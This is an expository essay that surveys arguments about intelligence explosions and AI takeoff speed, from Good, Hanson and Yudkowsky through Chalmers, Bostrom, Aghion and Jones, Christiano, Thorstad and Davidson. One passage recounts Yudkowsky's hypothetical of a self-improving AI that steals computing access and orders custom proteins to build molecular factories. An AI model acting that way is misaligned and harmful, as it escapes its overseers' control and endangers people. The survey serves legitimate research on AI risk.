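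Missing data can limit what intelligence can work out, even without chaos. Suppose 80 of 100 patients recovered after taking a drug, and 50 of 100 others recovered without it. Nobody knows why some took it and others didn't. Had all 200 taken the drug, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, because we don't know how the other 100 would have responded. Had none taken it, the rate could have been anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The ranges overlap, so nobody could conclude from these figures alone that the drug works. A more intelligent analyst might know relevant biology or design a better trial, but someone would still have to collect the data.

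In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A 2026 response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. If so, there is more room above human performance in both skills than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, though there may still not be much.

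Mathematics is at the opposite extreme from pinball. A proof needs no new measurements, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Many of the hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs have proofs in Lean. Genewein and colleagues also mention a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones.

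A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the formal assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement captures the intended claim and decide whether the result is interesting. No human mathematician could write hundreds of papers at once, so results like these show that machines can produce far more work than people. They are weaker evidence that machines can reach ideas humans can't, because a system that can check its own attempts can succeed partly by making a great many.

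Success in mathematics does not imply similar success in medicine or politics, where tests are slow and data incomplete. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligence, for the same reason they exclude AlphaGo. A system that can prove new theorems may have more widely useful abilities than a Go program, but showing this requires evidence from other fields.

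### One great mind or a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea that a single mind will rise far above humanity. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and that even human intelligence belongs largely to groups. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe did not understand how his grain accounts affected the economy, but the system he served was in practice more intelligent than he was.

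Evans and his co-authors find a similar pattern inside AI. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often simulate a debate between different points of view. They call this a "society of thought". In an earlier study of models including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, researchers amplified this conversational behaviour and concluded that it contributed to accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded models only for correct answers also made them more conversational.

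This evidence doesn't clearly count against a single great mind. If one model can simulate a whole debate, it may gain many of the benefits of a society without other minds. The historical argument is also incomplete. Chimpanzees also live in groups but have not developed writing or bureaucracy, so individual brains must have mattered too.

Evans and colleagues do not deny that intelligence could become radically more powerful. They expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in a system that grows like a city. This is close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, with people among its members. They also say the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they mean a change in how minds are organised, which is compatible with AI progress at any speed.

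Their argument does cast doubt on how much copying alone would achieve. Human groups gain from members who know different things and disagree. A million copies of one model could work on a million tasks, but on a single hard problem they might all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. They regard how much near-identical models can gain from working together as an open question. Engineers could train copies on different material, but the copies would then share what they learn less easily than identical systems do.

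## The argument for an explosion set out and disputed, 2008 to 2014

Even if machines can become far more intelligent than humans, they could take centuries to do so. Good was certain that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but for decades few academics examined the claim. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

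### One system or a whole economy

Both men expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve its own design, use the better design to find more improvements, and pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many firms to share the gains, because they would trade with one another and copy one another's advances. He thought the first new minds could well be emulations, which would be cheap to copy.

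Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers have found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. They keep the improvements secret and repeat the process until their costs are so low that they can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

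Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

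Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too indirect. He argued that the speed at which a process's output became an input to it was what mattered. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could change the system that did its thinking.

Hanson argued from economic history. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes his estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson thought monthly or even weekly doubling was possible. But he noted that success in farming and industry had been spread fairly evenly among competitors, mainly, he thought,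 because information leaked more easily than in earlier transitions.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued from the evolution of the brain that large gains in ability had not required exponentially more effort. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also pointed out that all the economic growth Hanson cited had happened without anyone being able to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons.

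Each body of evidence leaves a gap. Hanson had only two jumps to extrapolate from, and neither involved a change in the minds doing the work. The history of the brain does involve such a change, but chimpanzees couldn't copy the human brain, while a firm can often copy a rival's product. Yudkowsky himself read the growth in brain size as evidence that extra brain tissue brought growing benefits for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring was improving, and not as a direct measure of how much intelligence the tissue added.

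### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" was his term for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

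1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every step of his argument assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

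Chalmers supported the first premise in two ways. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone considering the question would be on such a planet. Partly for this reason, Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

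The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve and improving it produces more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation alone, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that if the first AI were an emulation, it would help people find an extendible method.

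The third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can design is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, the best machine it can design is 10 percent better than the best one people can design, so it scores 1.21 on a scale where people score 1. That machine can design one that scores 1.33, and so on.

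Chalmers listed three kinds of defeater that could stop an explosion: disasters such as nuclear war, disinclination to build more intelligent machines, and active prevention. He thought that disinclination or active prevention was more likely than a disaster to stop one. But when he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try it, because a foreign power might then build the machines first. The machines might also decline to create successors if they saw that doing so was against their interests.

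### When the gains shrink

The proportionality thesis matters because small gains compound. The table compares gains that stay at 10 percent with gains that halve each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on). Both cases start with human intelligence set at 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
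| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

If each generation is 10 percent more able than the last, ability grows by a factor of about 2.6 in ten generations. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the forty-ninth generation reaches it. But if the gain starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, ability never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

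Gains that shrink slowly enough for ability to grow without limit can still be nearly useless. If successive generations gain 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with the nth gaining 10/n percent, ability has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to rise tenfold.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he suspected that gains would grow rather than shrink. He observed that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison gives his view some support but doesn't establish it, since Turing also had rare training and worked at the right moment.

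Whether the gains shrink also depends on the scale. If ability rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 on one measure, its logarithm rises from 2 to 3 to 4, so a constant tenfold increase becomes an increase of a half and then a third. Chalmers accepts this and says the argument needs a measure close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as scientific reasoning. In this version, an explosion in programming might leave wisdom or happiness much as they were.

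Twenty-six commentaries followed, and in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about seven wholehearted sceptics. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum gain in every generation. This answers the formal point but leaves open whether the machines could keep achieving that minimum. Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the matter.

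Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant. He argued that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level even without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse.

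A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to apply equally well to teaching. A "superteacher" better than any other teacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because human brains can learn only so much. AI design may be different, since a designer can replace the brain as well as train it. Whether this would lead to an explosion depends on how much each better designer can improve the next one.

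### Returns on reinvested thought

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked how much more thinking ability an AI would gain by using its present ability to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He distinguished this from an ordinary economic speed-up. Hanson had modelled an emulation economy that doubled in size every few months, but the emulations never became more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would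 have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round.

Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, but he used k as a loose label for three positions on AI.

If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. Suppose, for example, that the return on thought grows only as the logarithm of the effort invested. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of effort return about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. A machine as able as John von Neumann might still exist under these conditions, but millions of copies would achieve little more than a single machine would.

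If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system matters much compared with the combined work of billions of people and other machines. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If k is well above 1, one system improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to more computers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it becomes intelligent enough to predict the structures of proteins, orders custom ones from laboratories over the internet, and uses them to build molecular factories. The scenario works only if returns are high at every stage, including several that depend on chemistry as much as on intelligence.

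He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that others could check it against the history of brains, chips and chess programs. This was useful because it would rule out some curves, but it left the central question open, since curves that fit the record equally well could still diverge once machines did the research.

### What each side of an explosion would see

Marcus Hutter asked who would notice an explosion if it happened. He imagined a society of digital minds, the "insiders", whose computing power keeps growing while ordinary people, the "outsiders", watch from the physical world. What each group observes depends on how the insiders use the extra power.

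| Use of the extra computing power | What insiders observe | What outsiders observe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up minds and their virtual surroundings equally | Life as normal, while the outside world slows down | Activity that soon becomes too fast to follow |
| Add more minds at the same speed | A larger society whose members are no more intelligent | Faster invention, and perhaps a more intelligent collective |
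| Speed up minds but not their surroundings | More time to think between observations | Better decisions, up to the limit of the available information |

If the speed of the whole digital world rose along a hyperbolic curve, its inhabitants could experience an endless future in a finite amount of outside time. The outside universe would seem to them to slow to a halt. But they would not need to become more intelligent, so Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

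Outsiders might be unable to recognise either. They could record events and replay them slowly until their equipment fell too far behind. After that, Hutter expects the digital society to look like noise, because perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. This assumes the computers use a fixed amount of matter. If the society kept converting more matter into computers, people would notice, since they would have to compete with it for resources or flee.

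Chalmers thought both insiders and outsiders would see more than Hutter allowed. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that still ran at their old speed, and they could notice the effects of better algorithms. Even a society confined to its own computers would probably affect the world outside. These are good replies for the early stages, when people could also judge the results by testing a new drug or checking a proof.

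Hutter was unsure whether intelligence itself could explode. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve, however fast it thinks. He thought people were probably far below the equivalent limit in the real world but couldn't rule out that they were near it. He also thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources was implausible, even with better algorithms. This view counts against a software intelligence explosion, so later researchers who take one seriously must explain how better algorithms alone could be enough.

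### Bostrom's rate equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reduced the question of speed to one relation:

rate of improvement = design effort applied / resistance to improvement

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving the system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". If people supply a constant effort and the resistance stays constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. This changes when the system does most of the design work itself, because effort then grows with its intelligence.

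If effort is proportional to intelligence I and resistance is proportional to I^m, the rate of improvement is proportional to I^(1−m), which is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 − m. Constant resistance (m = 0) gives exponential growth. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence (m = 1), it cancels the extra effort and growth is linear. If resistance falls as intelligence rises (m below 0), the equation has a finite-time singularity.

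Bostrom sorts transitions from human-level machines to superintelligence into three categories by how long they take. Even simple exponential growth can fall into any of the three, depending on the ratio of effort to resistance. The last two columns illustrate this with a hundredfold rise in intelligence.

| Transition | Bostrom's range | Example of a doubling time | Time for a hundredfold rise |
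|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | 10 years | 66 years |
| Moderate | Months or years | 2 months | 13 months |
| Fast | Minutes to days | 6 hours | 40 hours |

Bostrom didn't rule out a slow transition, but he took faster ones seriously because a system near the human level might be easy to improve. Developers might already own far more hardware than a new algorithm needed, and the machine could read a vast store of existing text. A project might also be missing a single insight, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it.

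*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a later part of the reading-group guide, calls the case for a faster transition weak. Spare hardware and unread text give one-off gains, and developers had probably used up both already, so the argument must rest on a huge increase in design effort. The case for a single missing insight is also weak, since human intelligence consists of many abilities and AI has mostly advanced step by step.

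The equation helps organise the disagreement, but it doesn't predict a date or a speed. Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, and nobody can measure the resistance ahead. The philosopher David Thorstad later judged that neither Bostrom's argument nor Chalmers's was particularly strong, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work.

### How the predictions have fared

AI progress so far fits Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights better than Yudkowsky's picture of a single system. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Several companies compete at the frontier, and none has used a secret insight to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

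Hanson's expectation about emulations looks worse, because machines that learn from data can already do much intellectual work, while a working emulation of a human brain remains a distant goal. The economy has not begun to double every few months either, although he expected that only once machines could replace most human labour.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that in the 2010s deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled up and generalised much earlier and faster than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. Part of his 2013 scenario also came true in a different order when AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by people, learned to predict protein structures without first improving itself into a general intelligence. AI can evidently solve difficult scientific problems well before any intelligence explosion.

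But he was right that AI could contribute to its own improvement more directly than Engelbart's tools did. Ord gives examples of AI systems finding better methods for training neural networks, designing a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, helping to write code for new AI systems, and running experiments to improve them. People still take part in this work, so it also resembles the cycles of mutually improving tools that Hanson described.

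The years since 2008 are weak evidence against a fast transition, because Yudkowsky's claim was about systems that can do the research themselves. Close competition might not last. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If the leader's progress became ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Rivals could still catch up by copying, as Hanson expected, but only if the leader's methods leaked faster than the leader found new ones.

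## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks, 2017 to 2024

US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity did not grow any faster. Many economists therefore doubted that automating research would be enough for an intelligence explosion, even if it supplied far more researchers.

### More researchers for the same progress

The figure comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues' 2017 working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the American Economic Review published in revised form in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so better-paid researchers count for more.

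Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
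| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides, makes the declines in productivity smaller and turns cotton's decline into a rise. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less productive, so ideas can get easier to find for a while.

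Nintil, a blog, questions the chip result because including Intel's spending greatly increases the decline in research productivity, which may mean that some companies got worse at research. The decline is 347-fold using Intel's spending alone, but even the most conservative measure gives an eightfold decline. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling took more people than the first.

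For the self-improvement loop, what matters is how quickly research productivity falls as the technology improves. Bloom and colleagues describe this with the equation

(1/A)(dA/dt) = αA^(−β)S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Their 2017 draft estimates β at 3.4 for the US economy, 7.2 for corn and 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of chip density therefore cuts research productivity by about 13 percent, while a doubling of the whole economy's productivity cuts it by about 90 percent. Chip research became so much less productive mainly because chip density doubled so many times.

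If AI does the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2−β). This is the earlier growth equation with p = 2 − β, so growth accelerates if β is below 1. With the economy's β, p is −1.4 and growth slows. With the chip figure, p is 1.8 and growth reaches a finite-time singularity. Chips, the most famous example of diminishing returns, would therefore meet the condition for an explosion if denser chips could produce proportionally more researchers and nothing else slowed progress, though in practice someone would also have to build the factories.

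Even steep diminishing returns leave room for a large acceleration. Assume that β is 3.4, that productivity initially grows 1.5 percent a year, and that automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight, after which effort stays constant. Growth would at first rise to about 150 percent a year, so productivity would double in just under two years instead of 46. After about 19 years, growth would be back at its old rate and productivity would be nearly four times its starting level, a gain that would have taken about 90 years at the old pace.

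The example assumes that 100 times as many researchers find ideas 100 times as fast. If they often duplicate one another's work, the initial jump is smaller. Bloom and colleagues test a version in which research effort is raised to the power of 3/4, so a hundredfold increase acts like a 32-fold one. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same research, points out that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation. Growth can continue as long as research effort keeps rising, and AI is one way to raise it.

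### The task that AI can't speed up

Another doubt is that some parts of research may stay slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 hours of the work instantly. The other ten hours remain, so the project finishes only ten times faster. In general, doing a share s of the work instantly speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Automating half the work in this way gives a factor of 2, and automating 99 percent gives a factor of 100.

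A laboratory may not achieve even the tenfold gain. If its computers already run experiments day and night, saving its staff 90 hours per project will not let it run more experiments. AI might choose better ones, but Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments among the inputs that could hold back the loop, along with human judgement and data.

However, tasks can often partly replace one another. For example, more careful analysis might replace some experiments. Aghion, Jones and Jones model this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, every task is needed in fixed proportion. The table applies their formula to a case where some tasks become infinitely productive and the people who used to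 do them move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 90% of tasks automated | Speed-up with 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2/3 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The tenfold figure is therefore the lowest in its column, and modest substitution raises the ceiling a great deal. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no ceiling. Whether bottlenecks are a serious obstacle depends on the elasticity, which differs between fields, so an economy-wide figure may be a poor guide to AI research.

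The ceiling also rises as automation continues. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, which produces steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. In one simulation, people end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the work they still do is essential and scarce.

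Full automation can make growth explosive. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite within a finite time. Their model produces a Type I explosion if machines make all goods and technology keeps improving. It can produce a Type II explosion if machines also do all the research, but only if existing ideas make new ones easy enough to find.

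In Aghion and colleagues' model, a singularity doesn't always require full automation. They combine the model's parameters into an index, and a value above 1 means a singularity. In one case, with an elasticity of 1, machines do half the tasks in production and half those in research. If output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, the index is 2. But this case assumes that past discoveries help later research. Replacing that assumption with the US figure of 3.4 from Bloom and colleagues lowers the index to about 0.3.

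Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why ideas might get harder to find, and AI would help with only one of them. The first is that human researchers need longer and longer to learn what is already known, and a machine that can absorb far more might not have this problem. The second is that the best ideas in a field may be running out, in which case a better researcher faces the same shortage. They compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't change what is in the pond.

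Physical tasks could hold back the economy even after an explosion in intelligence. The fastest computer of 2016 performed about 10¹¹ times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943, yet economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Power plants improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects "weak links" such as these physical tasks to slow the acceleration.

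Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies it to AI. Technology has made televisions and food cheap, but these goods are poor substitutes for healthcare and education, which take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth.

*Beware arguments from cost disease (2025)* replies that overall growth can stagnate while AI transforms broad sectors of the economy and living standards rise greatly. AI development could be one of the fast-growing sectors. Slow progress in construction or nursing would limit GDP growth, but it would hold back a software intelligence explosion only if AI research needed more from those sectors.

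### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, disputes the idea that a mind can improve without limit by redesigning itself. He argues that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so a newborn human brain placed in an octopus would probably not survive long on the sea floor. Much of human intelligence also lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. People with exceptional IQs rarely make exceptional discoveries, which suggests to him that their circumstances hold them back more than their brains do.

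Chollet adds that no individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. He expects any such mind to be the work of a civilisation and to contribute to that civilisation's gradual progress. Science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods for research. Yet he thinks its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources, because discoveries get harder and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

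Yudkowsky's *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argued that real environments share a great deal of structure, so one mind can do well in many of them. People reached the Moon even though evolution had not prepared them for it. A chimpanzee raised among people has access to human culture but still can't learn to do science, so the brain matters too. As he had against Hanson, Yudkowsky added that past progress, including scientific progress, came without any redesign of the brains that produced it.

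Both make good points about different parts of the problem. Chollet's argument weakens the case that a single machine could become powerful by thinking in isolation. It applies less to millions of AIs doing research with access to all human knowledge, because they would start with the culture he considers essential. Yudkowsky could cite AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human skill at Go within days by playing against itself. But computers can't yet simulate a clinical trial perfectly, as they can a game of Go.

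Chollet's claim about linear progress also depends on what one measures. US life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade according to Bloom and colleagues, while chip density has grown exponentially. His evidence supports the forecast that progress will remain steady in many fields more strongly than it supports the same forecast for AI research.

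### Mediocre before great

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI would transform the world quickly but doubted that the change would be sudden. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, someone will build one that is slightly worse. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it, and by the time the better one arrives, the mediocre one will already have sped up research and used up some of the easy gains.

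Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. He expected a slow take-off to bring large effects earlier, because weaker AI systems would already be changing the world.

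Defenders of a sudden take-off often point to human evolution, in which a modest change in the brain apparently led from chimpanzee-like abilities to space travel. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to develop technology. AI companies deliberately pursue useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss a huge gain that a small change would bring.

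He also addresses the jump that Amdahl's law seems to imply when automation goes from 99 percent to 100 percent. He argues that as machines improve, developers will find ways round the remaining human steps, even if the results are somewhat worse. By the time people leave the process, they should be adding only a little. This is plausible where machines can do a poor version of the human task, but not where a human signature is legally required or only a person can do the task.

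In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption might keep AI from having much effect on GDP until very late, so Christiano's test could fail even if AI itself improved gradually. So far, weaker AI systems have come first, as Christiano predicted. Some help with parts of AI research, but none can do all of it. But his argument sets no minimum time for getting from mediocre to great, so AI could pass through every intermediate level in three months.

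### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) combines several of these doubts. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will increase their intelligence at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He does not deny that machines could outperform people.

He first argues that accelerating growth that lasts through many orders of magnitude is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence. This is a strong objection to a singularity, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion that compresses five years of progress into one. That requires a much shorter burst, and the inputs to AI already grow very fast.

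Thorstad then appeals to the evidence that good ideas become harder to find. This evidence counts against a singularity in any field where β is above 1, but it need not rule out a large, temporary acceleration, as the hundredfold example shows. The chip figure shows that a fall in research productivity is not enough by itself to support his argument, which also requires a measurement of how fast productivity falls in AI research.

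Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle to a finite acceleration. If AI could speed up only half of AI research and the rest were strictly necessary, the pace of progress could at most double, which would hardly count as an explosion by any definition. If AI could speed up 90 percent, progress could be at most ten times faster, which would rule out a singularity but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

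The fourth objection is that physical resources such as energy are limited, and that engineers can shrink transistors only so far. Any such limit rules out literal infinity, but it rules out a large acceleration only if it is close to present technology. Shortages of electricity or chip factories could be that close, but they would matter less to a software intelligence explosion.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers can improve, such as computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, in which performance improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If each gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing power, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear progress.

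The choice of scale matters here too, because chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a player's rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The objection would also not hold in the same form if self-improvement made effective computing power grow faster than exponentially. It is still a reason not to treat a thousandfold rise in computing power as a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

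Thorstad also examines the two main positive arguments. One is Chalmers's, which supports his proportionality thesis by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers a small range of ability at one point in the history of computing, while the thesis has to hold across a long series of increasingly intelligent machines.

He argues that Bostrom's formula, which divides design effort by resistance to improvement, merely restates the question unless there is reason to expect resistance to stay low. Using spare hardware or finding a single missing insight might produce a rapid jump, but neither explains why growth would keep accelerating afterwards. Both criticisms succeed against a claim of sustained acceleration, but they do not rule out a jump large enough to be dangerous, which was much of what concerned Bostrom.

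Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect friction to bend the curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but add that nobody knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research. If the curve bends after a twofold gain, Thorstad is right in practice as well as in theory. A ten-thousandfold gain would still change society enormously, even though he would be right about the singularity.

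### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned much of this dispute into a model with adjustable numbers. Cunningham and colleagues credit it as an early formal model of how an AI take-off might unfold. It follows one loop:

1. Spending, better chips and better algorithms increase the effective computing power available for training AI.
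2. AI trained with more effective computing power can do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
3. It takes over those tasks in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms further, subject to diminishing returns, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

The model represents bottlenecks with the same kind of elasticity that Aghion and colleagues used, so tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. It also includes Christiano's gradual change, because AI automates tasks over time rather than all at once.

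Davidson defined take-off as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing power. He gave roughly even odds that take-off would last less than three years, and about a one in four chance that it would last less than one.

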